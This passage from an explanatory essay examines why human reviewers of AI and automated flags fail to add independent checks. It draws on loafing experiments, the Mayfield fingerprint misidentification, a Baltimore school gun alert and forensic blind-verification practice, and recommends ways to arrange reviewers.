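People with a partner checked a quarter fewer reports than people working alone. The second person therefore reduced the number of unchecked reports by about 13, whereas two fully diligent people would have reduced it by 25. Cymek and colleagues found no significant difference between pairs and individuals, but the experiment had too few pairs to rule out a useful advantage. Pairs gained most of their lead in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as time went on, while those with partners checked slightly less.

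If the partners had skipped reports independently, both would have skipped the same report about 25 times, but they did so 19 times. The loss therefore came from each person checking less, not from a tendency to skip the same reports. This may be because every report was equally easy to check. When some errors take longer to find than others, two hurried reviewers will probably miss the same ones.

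The psychologists Karau and Williams, whom Cymek and colleagues cite, think people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to matter. In the plant, one diligent person could check every report, so each partner could reasonably think the other was doing it.

### When people expect individual feedback

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the unchecked reports did no harm. Cymek's two later experiments, in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person.

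Other pairs did the same work but expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. Individually, they checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they now did better than people working alone. Only the expected feedback differed, so the pairs who did not expect it had evidently been able to do the checks but had not bothered.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly attributes over-reliance on AI advice partly to misaligned incentives in how such decisions are usually set up. Incentives have a limited effect, though, when reviewers lack the knowledge to spot an error, as many did in Beck and colleagues' study, whereas in the plant two clicks were enough to spot one.

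### Why loafing is different from copying

Nobody seems to have measured loafing in the review of AI flags, but the 25% loss in the plant experiment can be applied to the earlier example of 1,100 flags. One person working alone catches 900 of the 1,000 wrong flags and confirms 100. In a pair, each person catches 675 and confirms 325, assuming that people who don't look closely let the flag stand. If their errors are independent, both confirm about 106 wrong flags, slightly more than the 100 confirmed by one person working alone.

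The error correlation ρ in this example is zero, so an organisation that measured only ρ would conclude that its two reviewers were fully independent.

The pair does worse because each member already catches most errors when working alone. If working in a pair lowers each person's detection rate by 25% and their errors are independent, a second reviewer helps only when one person alone would catch less than about 89% of errors. Above that rate, a single reviewer who knows that nobody else will look would catch more errors than a pair.

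Copying raises ρ but doesn't change the first reviewer's error rate, whereas loafing raises both reviewers' error rates, even when neither can see the other's answers. To detect loafing, an organisation would have to compare the same people's error rates when they share a case and when they believe they are working alone.

### Sagan's argument about adding guards

After September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the plants less secure. He gave three reasons. One failure can disable several guards at once, as when one guard secretly works for the attackers. Guards may shirk because they rely on each other. And an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks, as a bank might if it lowered its fraud threshold because two people now check every flag.

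Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reproduces and disputes a calculation Sagan used to illustrate shirking. In it, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With two guards, each is 60% effective. Both fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the pair succeeds 84% of the time. With three, each is 45% effective and the group succeeds 83% of the time. With six, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero.

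Bunn replied that the collapse depends on subtracting a fixed number of points. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the group improves up to five guards and then declines slowly. The percentages below are calculated from the two writers' assumptions and assume that guards fail independently.

| Guards | Minus 15 points each time (Sagan) | Minus 15% each time (Bunn) | Minus 5% each time (Bunn) |
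|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers his version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, so they evidently expect guards beyond the first handful to be useful. He also notes that extra guards can make their colleagues more effective, since guards who expect attackers to outnumber them may run away, while those in a stronger force are more likely to fight. But he had no data on how strong any of these effects were. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation can't measure how strong the effects are in real facilities.

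In Cymek's plant experiments, the share of reports that each person checked fell from 78% to 59% when a partner joined. That is a drop of 19 points, so Sagan's guess of 15 points was not exaggerated for the second person. The main dispute is over what happens when a third person joins, and Cymek's experiments tested only pairs. Even Sagan's pessimistic model predicts that two reviewers, the usual number, do better than one, though well below the 94% that two fully diligent guards would achieve.

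### Groups that discuss an AI's advice

Reviewers who talk to each other may be less inclined to loaf, but they can also sway each other. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked American crowd workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction made by COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment algorithm that some US states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone, and 92 groups of two or three discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

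| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Groups followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so discussion made them trust it more but no better at telling its correct predictions from its wrong ones. The AI was right in about 57% of the cases in the pool, and a group that always followed it would have done about as well as the real groups.

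One possible reason, judging from the chat logs, is that some groups that couldn't agree used the AI's prediction as a tiebreaker. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote. If reviewers of AI flags did this, they would confirm every disputed flag, because the AI flagged every item in their queue. In the example with independent reviewers, that would raise the number of wrong flags confirmed from 10 to 190.

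Groups whose members had weighed defendants' race and charges differently in an earlier test relied less on the AI but were no more accurate. Choosing people who think differently from one another may reduce deference to a machine, but it doesn't give the group knowledge that no member has.

### Showing a second opinion beside the AI's

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested a simpler arrangement, in which one person decides after seeing the AI's answer and another person's. Crowd workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, 428 people saw either the AI's answer alone or both the AI's answer and that of an earlier worker, who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's answers.

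The second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. In a second experiment with 516 people, attributing the same opinions to another AI instead of a person made little difference. Accuracy fell in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

Second opinions had most of their effect when they contradicted the AI. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant followed a correct AI about 87% of the time without a second opinion and 67% of the time when a worker who usually agreed with the AI contradicted it. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 79% and 55%. Agreement from another worker did not make people follow the AI more. The Dutch firearms examiners, by contrast, disagreed much less when they knew a colleague's conclusion. In the film experiment, though, people had an answer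 from the AI before any colleague's support could sway them.

Some of the advice was also poor. One set of workers agreed with the AI on only 30% of reviews. Since the AI was right on 15 of 20, those workers could have been right on at most 55%. Second opinions that inaccurate give people a reason to doubt the AI but little help in deciding when to doubt it.

In a third experiment, 336 people could request the second opinion instead of always seeing it. Those who asked for it at least once relied less on the AI's wrong answers without rejecting correspondingly more of its right ones, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is promising but not firm, because people who ask for advice may differ from those who don't.

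The bigger problem is that participants seem to have paid little attention to the reviews. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant in the first experiment finished all 20 in just under three minutes, which is too fast to have read them in full. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of how people combine two opinions when they barely look at the item than of how a careful reviewer uses a colleague's view.

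Adding more AI opinions does not reliably help either. On two of the three tasks in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people advised by three AIs were more accurate than people advised by one (about 74% compared with 71% when judging incomes, for example). People advised by five AIs were not significantly more accurate than people advised by one. Some participants said they gave way when all three AIs disagreed with them, which is sensible only if the AIs don't share the same mistake.

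### Students and professional reviewers

Most participants in these experiments were students or crowd workers, and nothing bad happened if they missed an error. There is less evidence on professionals. NASA ran a parallel simulation with airline-style crews of pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for them too. But that study had no comparable group of pilots working alone, so it can't show whether having a second pilot helped.

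A radiologist or fraud analyst signs each decision and may have to answer for it, which resembles the individual feedback that removed loafing in Cymek's experiments. The resemblance is weak if nobody finds out which decisions were wrong, and an analyst can sign thousands but hear back about only a handful. Professionals also share their work for years, whereas the partners in the plant began to slacken in less than an hour.

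The simulators also differ from a review queue. Participants had several tasks to do at once, so skipping a check freed time for another task. Partners worked at the same time, while in a chain the first reviewer knows that someone will look later and the second knows that someone already has. These experiments therefore can't show whether the first or the second reviewer would make less effort.

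The automation was also right nearly all the time. A person who stops paying attention to such a machine accepts its answer. In a fraud queue where nine flags in ten are false alarms, the easy habit is to reject the flag, so loafing may leave fewer honest customers with blocked cards but let more fraud through.

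## Cases in which several reviewers confirmed the same error

In May 2004, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because several experienced examiners had matched his fingerprint to one from a terrorist attack in Madrid. The print from Madrid belonged to another man. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reconstructed the error from about 70 interviews and thousands of pages of documents in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The error led the FBI Laboratory to adopt blind verification.

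### How the FBI matched the wrong man

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of the fingerprints on the bag to the FBI through Interpol. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked features on one print and searched databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people. The computer returned up to 20 candidates from each database. Mayfield, whom police had arrested as a teenager, was fourth on one list. With the print, Green saw only an identification number and which finger it came from.

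Green began to think he had a match and asked Michael Wieners, one of the laboratory's three fingerprint unit chiefs, to look at the two images side by side. Wieners said the comparison looked good. Green then finished the examination and declared a match. He did not compare the remaining candidates, which was normal in the unit. A senior colleague had encouraged Green before he reached a conclusion that could be verified.

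FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience who worked on contract. Massey knew that a colleague had already declared a match. He waited for Mayfield's original inked prints, then confirmed the match on March 19. Wieners also agreed, without doing a full examination himself. The next day, another unit chief did what the FBI called a "peer review", which checked the report's format but not the basis for the match.

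Two other examiners looked at the prints informally at about this time. One found the image unclear and decided the comparison was too difficult to complete in the time available. The other noticed several differences, especially in the upper left part of the Madrid print, but also ran out of time and handed the prints back. This examiner may have mentioned the concerns to Green in passing. Of the four colleagues who looked at Green's comparison in March, only the two who agreed with it had any effect on the identification, which they strengthened.

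A formal disagreement might not have helped much either, because FBI rules sent disputes between an examiner and a verifier to a supervisor or unit chief, who could have been Wieners.

### How Spanish police found the error

On April 13, the Spanish police laboratory reported that its comparison was "negative". The laboratory used this word for any comparison that did not end in an identification, so the result could have meant a firm exclusion or only doubt. According to the Inspector General, Green and Wieners looked at the prints again. Two days later, the FBI Laboratory told its counterterrorism colleagues that it was "absolutely confident", without having asked the Spanish examiners for their reasons.

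Wieners flew to Madrid on April 21 to explain the match. The Spanish examiners had found eight similarities between the prints, but also several differences. The upper left part of the Madrid print didn't fit Mayfield's finger. Wieners attributed that part to a separate touch, possibly by another finger or another person. The Spanish examiners agreed to look again. Their director gave the prints to three teams and later to an outside expert, none of whom accepted the match.

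The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6, after reporters began asking about an American suspect. A judge let his lawyers choose an outside expert, and they picked Kenneth Moses from three people the FBI Laboratory had recommended. On May 19, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose finger also matched the upper left part of the print.

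| Who looked | What they knew | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Green, first examiner | Fourth on the computer's list | Match |
| Wieners, unit chief | Green's view, and later Massey's | Agreed without a full examination |
| Massey, verifier | An FBI examiner had declared a match | Match |
| Two FBI colleagues | At least one knew of Green's match | Saw problems, reached no conclusion |
| Spanish police laboratory | The FBI had declared a match | No match |
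| Moses, court's expert | The FBI had declared a match | Match |

Mayfield left jail the next day, after 14 days in custody according to the Inspector General. The FBI withdrew its identification on May 24 and apologised, but it did not accept the Spanish one. Four of its examiners, with 93 years of experience between them, had been unable to agree on whose print it was and declared the print of no value for identification. The laboratory did not formally name Daoud as the source until July.

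### The similar print and the known conclusion

Green had charted 15 points of similarity between the Madrid print and Mayfield's. Other FBI examiners later used ten of the same points to identify Daoud, and Moses relied on eight, most of them among those ten. The Inspector General found no systematic study of how rare such a close resemblance is, but published examples of similar prints from different people had shown no more than eight or nine such points. A blinded verifier would have faced the same resemblance, so the case includes a good deal of shared difficulty.

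The computer search made such a resemblance more likely, since Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database and the search could return only the most similar prints from other people. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about certified examiners, told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications, all but one of which involved a candidate from a computer search. His count doesn't include how many correct identifications also began with a search, but the pattern would be unremarkable only if a very large share of them did.

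The other five points on Green's chart had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General concluded that, after finding real similarities, the examiners had begun to see details in the blurred Madrid print that were only in Mayfield's. Vanderkolk, one of the investigation's consultants, warns examiners about this mistake. Hiding Green's conclusion from Massey would not have prevented it, because any verifier has to look at the candidate's print.

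It is harder to tell whether knowing the earlier conclusion also swayed the reviewers. Wieners admitted that it had biased him because he thought so highly of Green and Massey. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes on his reasoning. Several colleagues said he wouldn't have let another examiner's opinion influence him, and he did not depend on Green for work or promotion. Some members of an international panel that reviewed the case for the FBI called the later examinations "tainted". The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude that the FBI's verification procedure had stopped Massey from challenging the match.

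One of the Inspector General's reasons was that Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to offend, made the same error. But Moses also knew the FBI's conclusion, and in a later talk he described the moment when his mind shifted "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". An outsider who feels no workplace pressure can still trust a famous laboratory, so Moses's agreement provides little evidence about whether knowing the first conclusion matters.

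The Spanish examiners provide better evidence that knowing an earlier conclusion need not decide the outcome. They also knew that the FBI had declared a match, but they rejected it. They had been surprised from the start that an American would be involved, since the other suspects were local Moroccans. Spain also used a threshold of 12 matching points, and they had found only eight. Their different expectations and their different method both made it easier to disagree.

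Everyone in the table who reached a conclusion, except Green, knew of an earlier opinion, so there is no blinded conclusion to compare with theirs. How rarely FBI verifiers disagreed with anyone is more informative than anything known about Massey. Wieners had been a unit chief since 2001 and had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. In the first large fingerprint test, examiners working blind failed to reproduce about 15% of even the easier identifications. At that rate, thousands of identifications would have produced hundreds of disagreements.

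The gap also has innocent explanations. Many of the disagreements in the test were between "identification" and "inconclusive", FBI casework may have been easier, and examiners could have settled differences before they reached a unit chief. The Inspector General also suggests that first examiners may have been careful because they knew someone would check their work. Even so, it is hard to believe that verifiers who examined every print afresh would almost never have disagreed with the first examiner.

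Background information about Mayfield probably helped the error persist after March. The examiners did not know his religion or occupation when they made the match. By the time of the Spanish report, they had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have reconsidered the match more sceptically if it had pointed to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

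Summaries of the case can overstate the agreement. Stevenage and Pitfield (2016) write in *Fact or friction* that three fingerprint examiners verified the FBI analyst's match, but Massey was the only formal verifier. The other two would have to be Wieners, who did not do a full examination, and Moses, who came two months later.

### McKie, Rhode Island and Cole's collection

In Scotland, fingerprint experts attributed a mark from a murder scene to Shirley McKie, a police officer working on the investigation. She denied that it was hers, and prosecutors charged her with perjury. A jury unanimously cleared her, but Stevenage and Pitfield describe a long dispute over the print, including how many matching points an identification needed and why nobody had verified it blind. A public inquiry concluded in 2011 that the experts had misidentified the mark. Experts can go on defending a match for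 years when nobody can identify the print's true source. Mayfield's case ended quickly because Spanish police identified the man who had left the print.

An unusual resemblance can't explain every confirmed error. In a 2024 case at the Rhode Island crime laboratory, which Scurich and Albright mention briefly, three firearms examiners agreed that items matched even though their class characteristics differed. Class characteristics are features that all guns of a design share, such as the calibre or the number of grooves in the barrel. Items that differ in them can't have come from the same gun, and examiners normally see the difference easily.

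In the 2023 bullet test, only one of 280 participants falsely identified the bullet from a different type of gun. If three independent examiners each had that chance of error, all three would make it about once in 22 million comparisons. The Rhode Island items may have been harder than the test bullet, but they would have to be far harder to make three independent errors plausible, so something probably linked the three conclusions. Scurich and Albright treat the case as a failure to understand class characteristics, which three examiners with the same training could share. The second and third examiners could also have copied the first conclusion if they knew it.

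In 2005, Simon Cole, an American scholar of forensic science, collected mistaken fingerprint matches that had become public and found that other examiners had confirmed more than half of them. By itself, this shows only that confirmation by a second or third examiner doesn't guarantee a correct match.

### A school gun alert that staff had already cancelled

On October 20, 2025, police officers drew their guns on Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, then handcuffed and searched him. He had been holding a bag of crisps. An AI system called Omnilert, which searches images from the school district's cameras for guns, had flagged him. Unlike in the Mayfield case, the people responsible for checking the flag got it right. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline:

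- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent the alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** The district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a police department official who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct.
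- **7:23 p.m.** Police arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The principal did not know that the safety staff had cancelled the alert, according to findings by Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported in The Baltimore Banner. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation arrives as another text, which someone zooming in on a phone can miss. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

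The principal was in effect a blinded second reviewer, since the earlier reviewers' decision had not influenced the principal's judgement. Blinding is useful only if someone compares the answers before anyone acts. The safety staff should have arbitrated the disagreement, and the district expects administrators to work directly with them. Instead, the principal's report led to a police response, although three people had already rejected the flag.

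The timeline does not mention the school's officer looking at the image before calling the precinct. The request for officers also seems to have left out the uncertainty of the original alert, which had only flagged a possible gun for someone to check. More people had handled the flag by 7:23 than by 7:06, but the police acted on worse information. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the officers came to doubt the alert.

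Sending the alert to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police department, created another risk. Most were meant only to be aware of it, but any of them could misunderstand it and call for help. If each had a 1% chance of wrongly acting on a cancelled alert, independently of the others, at least one would do so 14% of the time. This is the "either confirms" rule from the earlier example, extended to 15 people.

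Accounts differ on why the system raised the flag. An Omnilert spokesperson said that lighting and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. The state investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen said that an officer had shown him the picture and that it looked like a bag of crisps to him, according to The Baltimore Banner. The three safety reviewers evidently saw no gun either, so the image did not mislead everyone.

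### What exposed errors leave out

Cole's figure can't show how often verification fails, because it leaves out the errors that verifiers caught. Suppose the examiners at one laboratory make 100 wrong identifications, and verifiers catch 95 of them. At another, examiners make only five, and verifiers catch none. Each laboratory releases five wrong identifications, all signed by both an examiner and a verifier. Someone who collected only the exposed errors couldn't tell which laboratory had the better verifiers.

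If a laboratory releases only verified identifications, every error that comes to light will have a second examiner's support, however good the verifiers are. Errors that verifiers catch rarely become public because nobody is jailed because of them. In Baltimore County, Omnilert has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. Reviewers must have correctly dismissed many harmless flags, but the public learned in detail about the one that led police to draw their guns.

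Stevenage and Pitfield describe a small experiment in which six fingerprint experts knew that a colleague would verify their conclusions. The experts made two false identifications, and the verifiers, who were not blinded, caught both. The experts also wrongly excluded the true source six times, and the verifiers caught none of these errors. In real cases, the two false identifications would have stayed inside the laboratory, while the six wrong exclusions might never have been discovered because the investigators would have had no suspect to wonder about.

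Known cases also leave out errors that reviewers confirmed and nobody later discovered. Mayfield was fortunate that Spanish police had Daoud's fingerprints from an immigration violation. They thought to check those prints only after finding documents with Daoud's name at the site of an explosion. Without the documents, the judge would have had a match supported by the FBI's verifier and by the expert Mayfield's own lawyers had chosen.

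## How to arrange reviewers so that each adds information

In 2004, FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every fingerprint identification, but let that person know the first examiner's answer. The EU has since passed a law requiring a two-person check for some AI flags, but it doesn't specify what the checkers may know.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14(5) of the AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face from a street camera with a database. An organisation may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The Act's preamble (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes one-to-one checks, such as a phone confirming its owner's face.

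The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for this group of rules. That is 16 months later than the original date in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Certain systems used by public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

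Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force could therefore be exempt in one country but not in another, even though a wrong match can lead to an arrest in both.

"Separately" seems to mean that each person has to do their own check, so a countersignature alone shouldn't be enough. But the article doesn't prohibit the second person from knowing the first one's answer, so the checks probably don't have to be blind. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, one of the two may be the person operating the system, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and an automatic log entry for each verification could be sufficient. An operator who picks a face from the candidate list and passes it to a colleague as a likely match could plausibly comply.

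Both people also know that the system has produced a match. Under the article, organisations should help them remain aware of automation bias, but in Skitka's flight simulator experiment, training about that bias reduced only one of two kinds of error. The rule also covers only matches that lead to action, so if the first person wrongly rejects a match, nobody has to look again.

### When OSAC recommends a blind check

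OSAC's recommendations go into more detail about what the second person may know, but they are voluntary. OSAC's 2019 draft recommends blind verification for single identifications from a database search, high-profile cases, poor or complex prints, and groups of marks that identify someone only when taken together. SWGFAST's *Standard for the Application of Blind Verification of Friction Ridge Examinations* (2012), from an earlier US working group, had a similar list but applied only to agencies that had decided to adopt blind verification.

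A newer draft, OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)* (2026), recommends that laboratories weigh the gain in accuracy against the risk of bias when deciding whether examiners should see each candidate's rank and score. It suggests, among other things, hiding both from the second examiner. That could keep most of the benefit, because the first examiner can still use the score to work efficiently. In the earlier example of a misleading score, two reviewers who did not see each other's decisions both confirmed 32.5 wrong flags when both saw the score and 10 when only one did.

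Under these lists, a case gets a blind check only if someone recognises it as difficult, but fingerprint examiners have made wrong exclusions on pairs they rated as very easy. A laboratory that follows OSAC's list should also send a random sample of ordinary cases for blind verification, or it won't find the errors that the list misses.

### Preparing the file

An organisation can make two reviewers more independent by having someone else remove irrelevant details that could sway them both before either opens the case. In the simulated face searches by Stewart and Kukucka, one such detail was a criminal record.

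It isn't always obvious which details to withhold from reviewers. The London arbitrators relied heavily on earlier mammograms, which are background information but also good evidence. A reasonable test is whether a detail would help a perfectly rational reviewer judge the item. By that test, a bank's reviewer needs the customer's payment history but not a note that the customer was rude on the phone. OSAC's *Technical Report for Task-Relevant Information in Friction Ridge Examination* sorts information this way for fingerprint examiners, but it does not cover database searches or verification, the stages that involve AI flags.

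The wording of the flag matters too. Scurich and Albright describe a US network that compares images of bullets and cartridge cases and sends examiners leads, each with the instruction that it "must be confirmed by a trained firearms examiner". The instruction is meant to stop anyone relying on the lead before an examiner has checked it, but it reads like an order to confirm the match. An instruction such as "Compare these two items" would be safer.

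### Judging before seeing the score

Forensic scientists have a method called linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner receives information. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, a fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may then revise the first analysis only within limits and must document any changes.

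The order is meant to prevent the mistake in the Mayfield case, where examiners began to see details in the blurred Madrid print that were only in Mayfield's. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because of the Inspector General's findings about circular reasoning in that case. An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information.

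The bank would first show the reviewer the payment and the account history. The reviewer would record a decision and a level of confidence, and the software would then show the score of 91 and the machine-written reason. The reviewer may change the decision at that point, but the software keeps both versions. This way the bank keeps the information in the score, which matters because a good machine can be right more often than the person checking it.

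Ghanem (2026) makes the same point about order in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write and test software. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer makes mistakes independently of the machine.

Reviewers know that the system flagged every payment in their queue. The bank could make this less certain by mixing in some payments that scored just below the threshold, which would also uncover fraud that the system missed. Reviewers also have a reason to give in if the bank demands a written justification only from those who still disagree with the machine after seeing the score. People in Beck's experiment had a similar reason, because they had to type a correction for every figure they rejected. Agreeing and disagreeing should take the same amount of work.

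The evidence for sequential unmasking with AI flags is indirect. Experiments show that scores and background details sway people, and recording an opinion before seeing them keeps at least that opinion free of their influence. This doesn't establish how much sequential unmasking would reduce the errors that two reviewers share, and some cases would still be hard for both.

### Keeping the second reviewer blind

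The second reviewer should get the same prepared file as the first, without the first reviewer's decision, notes, name or rank. This step has the most evidence behind it, from Dutch firearms casework and from breast screening in England and the Netherlands.

Hiding the first reviewer's decision is pointless if the bank sends only confirmed flags for a second review, because the second reviewer can then guess the decision. In the earlier example of 1,100 flags, the first reviewer confirms 190 and rejects 910. If the bank also sends 190 of the rejected flags, chosen at random, each case the second reviewer sees is equally likely to have been confirmed or rejected.

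Adding these flags will recover few errors, because only 10 of the first reviewer's 910 rejections were wrong, and a random 190 would include about two of them. The added flags mainly serve to keep the second reviewer blind and to show how often first reviewers reject correct flags. An organisation that cares more about missed cases could send all rejections for review, as breast-screening programmes effectively do, or concentrate on suspicious rejections. OSAC's 2026 draft recommends that periodic reviews focus on decisions that clash with the software's score, such as a "no hit" with a high score.

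Even careful organisations may achieve only partial blinding. OSAC's *Blind Verifications Assessment* (2025), a call for research on firearms examination, notes that most attempts at blind verification are not completely blind, and raises the question of how blind a verification needs to be. The bank's second reviewer could learn the first reviewer's decision from a case status, a blocked card or a chat with a colleague.

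### Settling disagreements and keeping the record

Nobody should act until the two answers have been compared. Otherwise police may respond to an alert that staff have already cancelled, as in Baltimore County. The software can compare the answers and automatically hold the case if they differ.

Arbitration is the right time to reveal the reviewers' reasons. An arbitrator who first judges the item blind, and then reads both explanations without names, can use their reasoning without being influenced by the reviewers' rank. Only disputed cases need arbitration, so this takes less work than it might seem.

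When two reviewers disagree, many organisations ask them to talk first. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Houston's forensic laboratory does this after blind verifications in its firearms section. The examiners reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 cases. They agreed after discussion in all eight, so the laboratory never had to call in a third examiner. They may have settled on the better-supported conclusion each time, but the results would look the same if they had deferred to whoever was more senior or more stubborn.

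For this reason, the organisation should keep both original judgements, with the time of each and a record of what each reviewer could see on screen. If the file contains only the agreed conclusion, a court or an auditor can't tell that those eight disputes happened. OSAC's 2026 draft recommends keeping each candidate's score and rank, the examiner's decision on that candidate, and a list of the candidates each examiner viewed. The logs the EU expects could store the same details at little extra cost.

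### Calling a second person only for disagreements

In a hybrid design, a person and an AI each judge the case, and a second person reviews it only if they disagree. This saves a lot of work when the first person and the AI usually agree, as they did in the design that the Scottish screening researchers simulated.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a hybrid review process for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. A caseworker first decides how much a household should receive. A language model then compares the decision with the documents in the file, and an experienced reviewer checks the discrepancies it flags. If staff time remains, reviewers go on to the cases without flags. In the simulation, a statistical risk score determined the order in which reviewers took the cases. Reviewing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times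 as much for the same reduction in errors.

Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes, that 80% of flags are real errors and that reviewers correct 80% of those. An hour of checking flags then corrects about 7.7 errors. Without a flag, checking one part of the case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so an hour of those checks could fix at most three parts, even if every part contained an error. The advantage persisted under a wide range of other assumptions, but nobody has tested the system on real cases.

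The model also can't flag income that an applicant never disclosed, because the documents contain no trace of it. In the simulated hybrid, reviewers of flagged cases check only the flags. If the caseworker and the AI both miss an error, no second person looks for it.

A hybrid fails badly if the organisation counts the original flag as the AI's assessment. The AI flagged every item in the queue, so the first reviewer can disagree with it only by rejecting a flag. In the example, the second reviewer would check the 910 rejections, of which only 10 are mistakes, and would never see the 100 wrong flags that the first reviewer confirmed.

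The organisation needs a different system for the second opinion. Suppose that system judges all 1,100 flags, also errs 10% of the time, and makes its errors independently of the first reviewer. The two would disagree on 198 flags. If a person settled those disagreements, people would make 1,298 judgements, compared with 2,398 if two people judged every flag and a third settled their disputes. Either arrangement would let through the 10 wrong flags that both reviewers confirm.

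This arrangement also depends on the reviewers making independent errors. If the second system's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, 55 wrong flags go through and people see half as many disputes. Ghanem warns that buying the second system from another vendor does not guarantee independence, because both vendors may have built on the same base model or trained on the same public data. The only way to know whether a particular pair is independent is to measure its errors.

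If the second person sends a disputed case back to the AI with a correction, someone should check the new answer. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems feedback after their first error in a simulated hospital case. A specific correction fixed 73.6% of the errors, while only telling the AI to reconsider fixed 24.8%. But in 30.2% of the corrected cases, the AI soon made a new decision that could harm the patient.

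### When open review is better

Some reviews only work if the second reviewer can see the first one's work. A blind verifier can't tell whether a colleague's notes support the conclusion, whether the colleague skipped a required step or whether the report lists the wrong finger. Forensic laboratories call this check a technical review and treat it as separate from verification. A sample checklist from OSAC (2019) covers, for example, whether the notes are legible and whether the examiner followed the standard for examining prints.

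Open review is also useful for training, because a newcomer learns more from reading an expert's reasoning than from being told only that they disagreed. It may also be the better choice when the first reviewer is much more skilled than the second and nobody competent is available to arbitrate.

The time available can also determine whether reviewers should work together or separately. When the flag is for a suspected gun in a school, they have a minute or two. Three people looking at the picture together will influence each other, but this may still be better than having them judge it separately, because someone would then have to compare their judgements before anyone could act.

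In most other cases an organisation can have both kinds of review, with the independent one first. OSAC's 2019 draft allows a blind verifier to see the first examiner's notes after recording their own conclusion. When collecting the material takes most of the time, as in a money-laundering investigation with hundreds of documents, the second reviewer can receive the documents the first one gathered, but not the conclusion. The second reviewer won't notice a document that the first one failed to collect, so in occasional cases the second reviewer should collect the documents from scratch.

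### What blinding costs

Blinding has two main costs. The second reviewer has to examine the item from the beginning, and there are more disputes to settle.

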